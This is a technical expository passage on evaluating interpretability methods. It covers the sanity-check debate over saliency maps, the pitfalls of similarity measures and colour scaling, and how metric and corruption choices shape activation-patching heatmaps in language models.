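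Applying the test requires a way to decide whether two maps are alike. In 2018, two groups at Google disagreed about whether integrated gradients had failed the test, and much of their disagreement was about absolute values, zeros and per-plot scaling.

### The two tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Julius Adebayo and five colleagues, ran the weight test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). In the *cascading* version, they replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. They drew a new map after each step, and randomizing all of Inception v3 took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others unchanged.

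The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares saliency maps from two networks of the same kind, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it matches more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. It can only memorize them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that the maps have to differ, because the features that help a network recognize an image may also help it memorize one.

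The paper compares maps with four measures. Two are *Spearman rank correlations*, one computed on the signed scores and the other on their absolute values. Each replaces the scores with their ranks within the map and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if the pixels come in the same order in both maps, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the two maps within small windows, using their averages, variation and covariance. The last measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) to compare the directions of the edges in each map.

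*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed its tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps did not change noticeably even when every weight was random. The paper reports the same failure for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. This is odd because the product should have changed when the Grad-CAM map did. A reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM images in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation images and appeared to be incorrect.

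Integrated gradients and the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input both gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception had random weights. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG similarity all stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On ImageNet, the signed curves for integrated gradients and plain gradients coincide, so by that measure integrated gradients passes as clearly as plain gradients, which the paper counts as a success.

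The measures also disagree about Grad-CAM. Its ImageNet maps changed as little as those of guided backpropagation when measured by SSIM, although the paper counts Grad-CAM as passing. The SSIM scores were probably high because Grad-CAM maps are so smooth that they hardly vary within a small window, and SSIM gives two nearly flat windows a high score whenever their averages are similar.

### Comparison with an edge detector

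An edge detector marks the places where an image's brightness changes abruptly. It uses no network and no training, so it can't explain a classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* opens with a figure that shows an edge detector's output beside saliency maps of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, and some of the maps look strikingly similar to that output. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most, and they also changed least in the randomization tests.

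A one-layer network shows how edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. Suppose the network slides a 3-by-3 filter over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Each pixel affects at most nine filter positions, and the gradient at that pixel depends only on which of those nine outputs are positive. Across a uniform patch of sky, the same positions are positive everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a roof, the pattern of positive outputs changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even if the filter's weights are random.

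The comparison is a good reason not to trust a map just because it follows an object's outline. It doesn't prove that a method ignores the network, since networks do use edges. One reviewer pointed out that a single convolutional layer with pooling is more or less an edge detector, so a correct explanation of it should show edges.

### Signs and black pixels

The dispute began with a bolder claim in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks. They compared maps by eye and by rank correlation, using 200 images from each dataset.

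Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent integrated gradients, replied in *A Note About* that the analysis had produced this result for their method because it took absolute values and included pixels that score zero whatever the network does. They added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

An invented image of ten pixels illustrates both objections. Eight pixels are black and two are ink, and the baseline is an all-black image.

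| | Ink pixel 1 | Ink pixel 2 | Each black pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Randomized network | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 |

Each ink pixel's effect has opposite signs in the two networks, and the pixel with the larger effect in one network has the smaller effect in the other. The signed rank correlation is −1, the minimum. Taking absolute values raises it to 0.98, because the eight black pixels tie for last place in both maps and the two ink pixels take the top two places. Without the black pixels, the absolute correlation is also −1.

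With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero in every network, and nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. If two maps share a fraction $z$ of zeros and their other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{1 + z + z^2}$$

For $z = 0.5$ this gives 0.86, consistent with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly that gave a value above 0.8. For $z = 0.8$ it gives 0.98. If the two networks' explanations matched perfectly at every ink pixel, the correlation would rise only from 0.98 to 1, so on MNIST this measure can barely distinguish identical explanations from unrelated ones.

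Keeping the signs also largely solves the problem with black pixels. Zeros then rank between the positive and negative scores, so they no longer create agreement between maps whose signs are unrelated. In the reply's experiment, which averaged over 50 MNIST images, the signed correlation dropped to 0.0 with the black pixels still included.

With signs removed and black pixels left out, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly attribute the remaining correlation to brightness. A white pixel differs more from a black baseline than a dark gray one does, so it tends to get a larger score whatever the gradient is. When they multiplied the images by random vectors instead of gradients, the resulting maps had an average correlation of 0.424, about the same as the remaining correlation between the trained and randomized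 networks.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the gradients are independent, normally distributed random numbers instead of coming from a network, the logarithms of two such scores still have a correlation of 0.45.

### The total that min-max scaling hides

In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly show positive and negative scores separately, and parts of a handwritten 8 switch from positive to negative as more layers are randomized. The trained network's map highlights whole strokes, while the maps from the randomized networks look disjointed. They also criticize their own pictures because each map is scaled to its own minimum and maximum, which hides the strength of the scores.

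Because of completeness, the total of the scores still shows that strength. Sundararajan and Taly printed it under each map, and it approached zero as the layers became random. In the ten-pixel example, the total falls from 0.40 to 0.02. But min-max scaling gives both maps the full palette and the same background color, at position 0.25. With shared, symmetric limits of −0.60 and 0.60, the randomized network's ink pixels would be at 0.49 and 0.53, almost the same neutral color as the background.

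This argument depends partly on the researchers' choice of small random weights. Their standard deviation was only 0.01, which makes signals shrink as they pass through the network. Larger random weights could produce a large output for some class, and the scores in the map would then add up to a large total. A total near zero can also come from strong scores that cancel, such as 5 and −5. Shared color limits would therefore make some randomized maps fade, but not all.

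### The answer in the NeurIPS paper

The workshop paper now carries a note saying that the NeurIPS paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaces it and addresses these concerns. The NeurIPS paper shows both absolute-value and signed maps and reports the rank correlation for each, which largely concedes the point about signs. It no longer includes plain gradients or integrated gradients among the methods that fail outright.

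The paper concedes less about scaling. It normalizes maps to the range from −1 to 1 and acknowledges in a footnote that this hides some properties, including the sum of the attributions in integrated gradients. It contends that such properties "will not affect the manner in which the output visualizations are perceived".

If each map has its own color limits, the footnote is true, but only because readers cannot see the total. If the maps share limits, the footnote is a prediction about how people will read them, and it seems doubtful for a map that fades almost to a uniform color. Neither group tested the footnote's claim on readers. Sundararajan and Taly agree that someone needs to study how people interpret the difference between maps from trained and random networks, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked what conclusions people should draw from the maps.

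The reply is also incomplete, because it covers only MNIST. Few pixels in an ordinary photograph exactly match the baseline, so shared zeros can't explain why the absolute correlation also stayed high on ImageNet. The NeurIPS paper tests another explanation by multiplying each ImageNet photograph by two different random vectors. The two products remained similar, which suggests the input dominates the product in photographs too. This is the same brightness effect that left a correlation of about 0.4 on MNIST. One reviewer thought the effect held mainly for MNIST's black backgrounds and blamed the methods for giving black a special role. The reviewer raised the paper's rating after the authors added some ImageNet results, but still wanted more.

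Removing signs can't be the whole explanation either, because the NeurIPS paper computed SSIM and HOG similarity on maps that kept their signs, and both stayed high for integrated gradients. The HOG result isn't surprising, since standard versions of HOG record the angle of an edge but not which side has the higher value, so swapping positive and negative scores doesn't change the result. Two maps that trace the same bird can therefore have high HOG similarity even if they disagree about which parts of the bird count for or against the class.

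Signed colors didn't remove the resemblance entirely. In the label test, the signs of integrated gradients changed, but the shape of the digit was still clearly visible. The NeurIPS paper warns that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. That seems right for someone who looks only at the shape, though a reader who knows to compare the colors would have a better chance of noticing the difference.

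### Dividing by the maximum

The NeurIPS paper normalizes each map by its largest absolute score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022) argue that this adds noise to the comparison, because the maximum depends on a single pixel and varies more from sample to sample than most other summaries of a map. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of pixels. If scores are normally distributed, the largest magnitude is typically about 3.4 standard deviations for an MNIST image (784 pixels) and about 4.4 for a 224-by-224 photograph (50,176 pixels).

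Suppose two maps each have 100 pixels. In both maps, 99 pixels score 1. The last pixel scores 10 in the first map and 5 in the second. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives the 99 unchanged pixels a value of 0.1 in the first map and 0.2 in the second, so they appear to have doubled.

Binder and colleagues instead divide each score $A_i$ by the root mean square of the map's $n$ scores:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{A_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j^2}}$$

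This puts the 99 pixels at 0.71 and 0.90, a difference of 27 percent instead of 100 percent. The standard deviation measures distance from the map's average, which has no particular meaning in these methods. They chose the root mean square instead because it measures distance from zero, the estimate for a pixel that contributes nothing.

They also point out that scaling a map for display and scaling it for numerical comparison are separate tasks. Dividing by the maximum puts the scores in the fixed range needed for display, but a comparison needs a divisor that a single pixel can't change sharply.

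The choice of divisor can't affect the rank correlations, though, because dividing a whole map by a positive number leaves the order of its pixels unchanged. The central disagreement about integrated gradients therefore doesn't depend on it. SSIM is more vulnerable. For a window in the first map and the same window in the second, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c + 2 m_1 m_2}{c + m_1^2 + m_2^2} \times \frac{k + 2 v_{12}}{k + v_1 + v_2}$$

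where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages of the two windows, $v_1$ and $v_2$ their variances and $v_{12}$ their covariance. The constants $c$ and $k$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. For maps that run from −1 to 1, the usual value of $k$ is 0.0036.

Two windows of unrelated noise from different maps, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, have an SSIM of 0.04, which is correctly close to zero. If each map also contains an outlier outside the window that is ten times as large as its previous maximum, dividing by the new maximum reduces the standard deviations to 0.02 and raises the SSIM of the same two windows to 0.82. Scaling for display can thus make unrelated maps count as similar, even in a numerical comparison.

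Dividing by the root mean square reduces this sensitivity to outliers but still discards the overall strength of the scores. To address Sundararajan and Taly's point about the total, researchers therefore have to report it separately.

### What random top layers leave intact

Binder and colleagues also object more broadly to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization. They compared the randomization results with those of an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. The occlusion test replaces the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measures how far the network's output for the class falls. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than gradients and integrated gradients, and so did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Bach and colleagues' method of dividing the output among the pixels. The order was reversed in the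 randomization test.

Binder and colleagues argue that gradients may do well on the test partly because they are often noisy in deep networks. The SSIM formula gives two maps with no covariance a lower score than two similar maps with some positive covariance. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, likewise treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

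They also argue that a good explanation should sometimes persist after randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should score near zero both before and after the top layers are randomized. When they randomized everything above layer 12 in the network VGG-16, the LRP maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, and still marked the lake and the grass as unimportant.

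Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay influential as well. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. With random weights, if the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.03$$

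If the weak group has nine times as many inputs, the chance is still at most 9 percent. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomizing a layer near the top changed the outputs so little that a faithful explanation should hardly have changed either.

These are good arguments against treating a bigger change as a better result, but they are less convincing as a defense of guided backpropagation. They depend on some trained layers remaining below the random ones, but the cascade continues until every weight is random, and even then guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map. The occlusion test is imperfect because blurred patches create images unlike those the network trained on, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Several of them also helped develop LRP, so both sides of the dispute have defended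 their own methods.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They would use the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Similarity measures in later papers

Researchers still use absolute values. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) introduce an image classifier designed to make each patch's contribution visible. They randomize its layers and report the "absolute rank correlation" and the absolute Pearson correlation between the maps from before and after. They treat values below 0.5 as a sign of large changes and conclude that the maps show what the model sees.

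The paper doesn't specify whether it takes the absolute value of the scores or of the correlation. Taking it of the scores hides patches that switch from supporting a class to opposing it. If it is taken of the correlation instead, a perfectly reversed map, with a correlation of −1, looks the same as an unchanged one. Signs matter here because the contributions add up to the model's output for the class. The limit of 0.5 is also hard to interpret without knowing how strongly unrelated maps correlate. That correlation was 0.424 for integrated gradients on MNIST's ink pixels, but it could be higher or lower for this model.

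Other recent papers have found similar problems with different measures. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on explaining medical image classifiers, compares maps by *cosine similarity*, which treats each map as a long vector and measures the angle between the two, with 1 meaning the same direction. After complete randomization, the cosine for the model's built-in map was still 0.963. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps was 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper concludes that cosine alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. Even two unrelated maps have a cosine of about 0.96 if their scores vary by about 20 percent around the same positive average, because the shared average dominates the calculation.

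When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, the maps from one method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. A paper that reported only SSIM could describe this method as fairly sensitive to the weights, while one that reported only rank correlation would have to call it insensitive.

*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of shared zeros in a weather-forecasting model. Most of the model's inputs have almost no effect on the forecast for a given place, and these many near-zero scores would raise the rank correlation "in a meaningless way", so the paper uses Pearson correlation on the scores themselves. However, a few very large scores can dominate Pearson correlation. The paper also compares randomized models with one another as a control. Maps from the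 trained model were less similar to the randomized models' maps than those maps were to each other, so integrated gradients did fairly well here.

Even a sound measure of similarity between maps can miss a change in the network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents an explanation as a set of weighted paths from the output back to the input. During cascading randomization, the paths of the trained and randomized networks differed clearly even where the maps remained similar. Different sets of paths can add up to the same pixel scores, so similar maps don't prove that the two networks are doing similar calculations.

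### Method, measure or picture

The evidence that the method itself failed is strongest for guided backpropagation. Its maps stayed the same, both visually and on every measure in the NeurIPS paper, with or without signs, so a different palette or correlation measure would not change the result on those images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this indirectly, because every method in its experiments that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, and guided backpropagation modifies them.

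But the failure is partly due to the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects and trained one network to identify the first object and another to identify the second. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to identify, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a method that responds to the network and one that only traces edges may highlight the same thing. Guided backpropagation maps therefore sometimes depend on the network, but a map of a single-object photograph is poor evidence of what the network learned.

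For integrated gradients, the near-perfect correlations on MNIST are a failure of the measure, because absolute values combined with shared black pixels would produce them for almost any two networks. The scores do change sign and lose total strength, but a figure hides the sign changes if it drops the signs, and hides the loss of strength if it gives each map its own color limits.

The bird's outline persists because the definition of integrated gradients includes multiplying by the input, so a signed palette with shared limits wouldn't necessarily remove it. The outline isn't an error in the scores either, because a pixel's contribution relative to a black baseline depends on how far the pixel is from black. But it is a mistake to take the outline as evidence that the network has learned to recognize a bird, because a network with random weights can produce much the same outline.

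## Heatmaps of heads and layers in language models

Researchers who patch language models have to choose what to plot as well as the color limits and palette. Two heatmaps of the same heads on the same prompts can differ because one shows probabilities and the other shows logits, or because the researchers corrupted the prompts in different ways. Changing the palette can't remove these differences, since they come from what was measured.

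The studies in this section varied the plotted quantity, but none tested palettes or color limits on readers. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a patching tool for people without a technical background. They observe that nearly all the evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other kinds of methods, such as saliency maps. Some readers may struggle with the heatmap format itself. In a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, ten rated themselves as slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps.

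### Dividing by the gap between two runs

A normalized patching effect divides the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, this denominator is small, and a trivial change can look like a full recovery. In the following invented example, the patch raises the logit difference by 0.2 on every pair of prompts:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Denominator | Normalized effect |
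|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4.0 | −4.0 | −3.8 | 8.0 | 0.025 |
| Pair 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Pair 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.00 |

On a diverging palette, the same small change appears almost white for pair 1, full red for pair 2 and full blue for pair 3. The blue is especially misleading because the patch moved the model toward the right answer. The sign flipped only because the model favored that answer more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one.

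The order of averaging and dividing also matters. For pairs 1 and 2, the average of the two ratios is 0.51. Dividing the average change (0.2) by the average denominator (4.1) gives 0.05, a tenth as much. *Whose Effect Is It?* uses the second method, which prevents a pair with a tiny denominator from dominating the average. The first method gives every pair equal weight, including pairs on which the model has almost no preference to restore.

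Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*. They patched three models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. The clean and corrupted runs use the same question, but the two objects are swapped in the image. They kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly in both runs. This filter guarantees a positive denominator, so it would remove pair 3 but keep pair 2.

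One of the models, Gemma3-4B, did no better than chance when asked whether an object was in front of or behind another. Stöhr and colleagues also replaced the outputs of groups of heads with averages and measured what share of the logit difference remained. On the front-or-behind images, this share fluctuated erratically, which they attribute to its small denominator. They also treated one patching heatmap for this task as noise. It covered the heads in Gemma's vision encoder, which processes the image. No vision-encoder head in any of the three models scored above 0.05 on the other tasks, but some did in this heatmap, so anyone who saw only the heatmaps would probably have found this one the most interesting.

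Normalized effects can also exceed 100 percent. *Whose Effect Is It?* describes a case in which researchers trained a method to find a single direction in a model's internal state that represents sentiment. Copying only that direction from one run to another scored 109.8 percent, while copying the whole state scored exactly 100 percent. In a similar experiment on movie reviews with the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction scored about 300 percent.

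One part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state because the other parts may have the opposite effect. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so if the whole state scores 1.0 and one direction scores 3.0, the rest must score about −2.0. The training objective rewarded directions with large effects, and changing it to match the whole-state effect removed most of the excess. A heatmap with an upper limit of 1 would hide the excess by giving the learned direction and the whole state the same color. With a limit of 3, a complete restoration would be only a third of the way up the scale, which would make the excess look like stronger evidence than it is.

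### Probability and logit difference

If a model has only two possible answers, the probability of the right one depends on the logit difference $D$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

This curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same change in $D$ can have very different effects on the probability:

| Logit difference before patching | After patching | Increase in probability |
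|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4 | 1.6 percentage points |
| −1 | 1 | 46.2 percentage points |
| 4 | 6 | 1.6 percentage points |

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point. They argue that most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits, because each component adds its output to the model's running state. Probabilities exaggerate effects near the threshold and shrink the others, which makes plots "overly sharp". In their example, they patch GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly but the probability jumps, and after layer 18 the probability hardly changes. The answer's rank jumps even more abruptly around layer 15, where "Paris" overtakes its last competitors, and doesn't reflect any other changes.

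On a single prompt with two answers, switching from logits to probabilities works like a nonlinear color scale, because it changes the spacing between the heads' effects but not their order. Averaging over prompts can also change the order. For example, two prompts might have corrupted logit differences of −6 and −1. One head adds 4 on the first prompt and nothing on the second, while another adds nothing on the first and 2 on the second. The first head has twice the average effect in logits (2 against 1) but only a quarter of the average effect in probability (5.8 percentage points against 23.1). No color scale can recover one ranking from the other, because the averages don't contain the results for each prompt.

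In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda measured how much the choice of metric matters. They ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They patched its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the components that alternate with attention in a transformer, at every token (a word or part of a word). They added up the effects over all layers and compared the last token of the subject's name with the tokens in the middle of the name. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

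They repeated the comparison after corrupting the prompts with random noise instead of swapping landmarks. The ratio was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so which part of the name appeared to matter more depended on the measure. A researcher looking for where the model recalls a fact could reach opposite conclusions from the two heatmaps.

Measuring probability can also hide harmful heads. Zhang and Nanda patched every attention head of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts in which, for example, John hands something to Mary. Earlier research had found two heads that work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11, when they measured probability. On the corrupted prompts, the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 0.03, and a probability can't fall below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. This head scored −0.022,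 while their rule for counting a head as detected required about −0.027. With logit difference, they detected both heads under the same rule.

When a stronger corruption replaced all the names, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005. Measuring probability then missed both harmful heads, while logit difference could still detect them. This problem would be hard to notice in a heatmap. If the best head raised the probability by 0.30 and the color scale had symmetric limits, a head that completely suppressed the correct name would get at most a tenth of the full blue.

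Logit difference can also mislead. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a patch that only damages the model can appear to help, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit and damage narrows the gap. For example, if the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −4, a patch that makes the two logits equal raises the difference from −4 to 0. Its normalized effect is 4/8, or 0.5, even though it transferred no information about the right answer from the clean run. On a white-to-red palette, the component would look half as important as one that fully restores the clean logit difference.

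They recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately, and recording several measures for each patch so that researchers can plot them all. This adds little computing time, since most of it goes into running the model. If the plots show the same pattern, the choice of measure probably isn't responsible for it.

### Noise, token replacement and sliding windows

Researchers can corrupt a prompt by replacing the important words with similar ones or by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of those words. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods when patching the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which hardly stood out when they replaced words instead. The peak was two to five times as high with noise across different settings.

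The scores themselves changed, so this difference comes from a measurement choice. Shared color limits would show the difference correctly, but researchers couldn't use them to explain it or to determine which heatmap better shows how the model recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacing words because the noise creates inputs unlike the model's training data. They don't go as far as calling the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, replacing words gave the sharper peak.

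Their best evidence against noise comes from GPT-2 small. Head 10 in layer 0 normally helps the model notice that a name appears twice. With noise, the head appeared to hurt performance, so a diverging palette would have colored it blue. Noise also affected certain later heads that copy the correct name. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 58 percent of their attention on average. With noise, they gave it 26 percent and the other name 21 percent. Swapping the names instead preserved the heads' normal behavior.

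The choice of which words to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of John, patching found at most one of the three main name-copying heads. When they changed the names in the opening clause instead, almost every method found all three. A head that looks unimportant in one heatmap may therefore handle information shared by the original and corrupted prompts.

Researchers sometimes patch a *sliding window* of several neighboring layers together and plot the result at the window's middle layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding the effects. Joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. Patching single layers gave a fairly weak peak.

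These factors apply on top of the increase from adding layers together. If five neighboring layers each had an effect of 0.02, their sum would be 0.10, and a factor of 1.75 would raise it to 0.175. The heatmap would then show almost nine times the effect of any single layer. The joint effect may be real, since the layers may work together or keep corrupted information from passing between them, but researchers would be wrong to credit it to the one layer that labels the column.

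Patching a window of layers also spreads an effect across neighboring columns of the heatmap. If only layer 15 had any effect, a ten-layer window would color about ten columns, because ten different windows would include that layer. A reader could easily mistake this for a broad group of layers that all store the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects seem small.

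### Cells that are almost certain to be bright

Some parts of a model, such as the first layer's MLP in GPT-2, have a large effect on nearly any task. Zhang and Nanda mention in a footnote that the effects in the first three layers are large for this reason, and they set those effects aside. Their windows covered five layers, so the windows centered on layers 0, 1 and 2 all included layer 0. The MLP in layer 0 could account for all three bright columns.

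An outlier layer can leave the rest of a heatmap nearly blank. Suppose the first MLP layer has an effect of 0.90, a middle layer has 0.15, and the middle layer's neighbors have 0.03. If the color scale runs from 0 to 0.90, the middle layer falls at 0.17 of the scale's length and its neighbors at 0.03, so the heatmap suggests that only the first layer matters. If the first layer is left out, the upper limit drops to 0.15, and the same cells move to 1.00 and 0.20. This makes the middle layer much easier to find, but it exaggerates that layer's importance unless the caption mentions the omission.

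Heatmap cells at the end of the network have a similar problem. The model computes its output from the last layer's state at the last word position, so copying that whole state from the clean run must restore the clean output and give a normalized effect of exactly 1, as *Whose Effect Is It?* proves for any model of this kind. A bright cell there confirms that the patching code works but doesn't show where in the network the model produces the answer.

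*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, a paper on a small model trained on a number theory problem, may contain an example. Its figure has one panel for each of two layers, and the second shows a "perfect spike" at the position of a special summary token. If this is the model's last layer and the model computes its answer from that token, the spike was guaranteed. In that case, the first panel is the informative one because it shows where the relevant information was before it moved to the summary token.

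Some researchers leave out such layers deliberately. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a paper on questions that require combining several documents, plots attention only for layers 1 to 26, omitting layer 0 because the initial word representations dominate it. The paper states the range and the reason, so readers know that a missing column doesn't mean there was no attention.

### The 2022 causal-tracing heatmaps

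Some of the best-known patching heatmaps are in Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added noise to the subject's name, restored one part of the model to its clean state, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A figure shows the average results for 1,000 facts in three heatmaps, one for the model's full internal state, one for the MLPs and one for attention.

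Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the full state at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6 points at the last subject token and had a larger effect at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model processes the subject's name.

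The captions don't give the color limits or specify whether the three panels share them. If the first panel includes the final layer, its highest score must be the full 18.6 points, because restoring the last state restores the output. With shared limits of 0 and 18.6, the early peak for the full state would be at 0.47 on the color scale, the MLP peak at 0.35, and attention at the last subject token at 0.09. If each panel had its own limits and 6.6 were the highest MLP score, the MLP peak would rise to 1.00, while the early full-state peak would stay at 0.47 despite being the larger effect.

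Separate palettes discourage direct comparison between panels, but they don't show how much larger one effect is than another. Stanford NLP's *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a tutorial that reproduces the experiment, uses purple for the full state, green for the MLPs and red for attention. According to its plot titles, the purple panel shows the effect of restoring one layer at a time, while the green and red panels show the effect of restoring ten. A green cell and a purple cell in the same column would therefore represent different interventions even if the panels shared color limits.

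The conclusion about MLPs doesn't depend on the colors, though, because the paper gives the numbers. It also shows the same averages as line plots with 95 percent confidence intervals, which make it easier to compare effect sizes and see the uncertainty. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the MLPs corrupted while restoring earlier states. The lowest layers then lost their effect, but this did not happen when the researchers kept attention corrupted instead.

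Zhang and Nanda's results are a more serious challenge because they concern the scores. Meng and colleagues corrupted the input with noise, measured the effect in probabilities and restored sliding windows of layers. In GPT-2 XL, noise and windows both raised the middle-layer peak, and probabilities shifted the effect toward the last subject token. The peak would have looked much weaker with replaced words instead of noise, logit differences instead of probabilities, and single layers instead of windows, though this doesn't prove that it is false.

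By 2026, at least some patching papers report more of what readers need. Stöhr and colleagues define the normalized effect, explain what red and blue mean, and give the range of scores for each model. The ranges are quite different:

| Model | Heads in the language part | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | −0.08 | 0.26 |

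If the color limits were −1 and 1 for all three models, InternVL's strongest head would be only about a quarter as red as Gemma's, but if each model had its own limits, both would be fully red. Stöhr and colleagues observe that individual heads matter less in the models with more heads, which readers can check from the numbers regardless of the colors. These results could also be shown without heatmaps. Lincroft and colleagues describe line plots across layers as the usual format for patching, and heatmaps as the usual format for showing which word each layer would predict.

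### What pale cells leave out

Like a hard threshold, a pale background can hide effects spread across many components. In the vision encoders that Stöhr and colleagues studied, patching a single head never restored more than 5 percent of the logit difference, apart from in the heatmap they dismissed as noise. But patching the encoder's entire final output restored between 98 and 100 percent. The information is probably spread over so many heads and image positions that patching any one head has little effect.

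Backup heads can also make an important component look weak. When researchers disable a head, another one sometimes compensates for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it compensated for about 70 percent. A head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.3. They consider the remaining effect large enough to notice in most cases, but it would be easy to miss in a heatmap whose color limits are based on a much stronger head.

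A few strong cells on a pale background can also look like a complete explanation. Stöhr and colleagues found that replacing the seven highest-scoring heads in Ministral with their averages removed more than 90 percent of the logit difference, even though those seven are fewer than 1 percent of the heads in the model's language part. But when they kept those seven and replaced all the others, the behavior did not come back, so it also depended on heads with pale cells. In the three models, more than half of the behavior survived only when at least 71 percent of the heads stayed intact.

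### Attention weights and contributions

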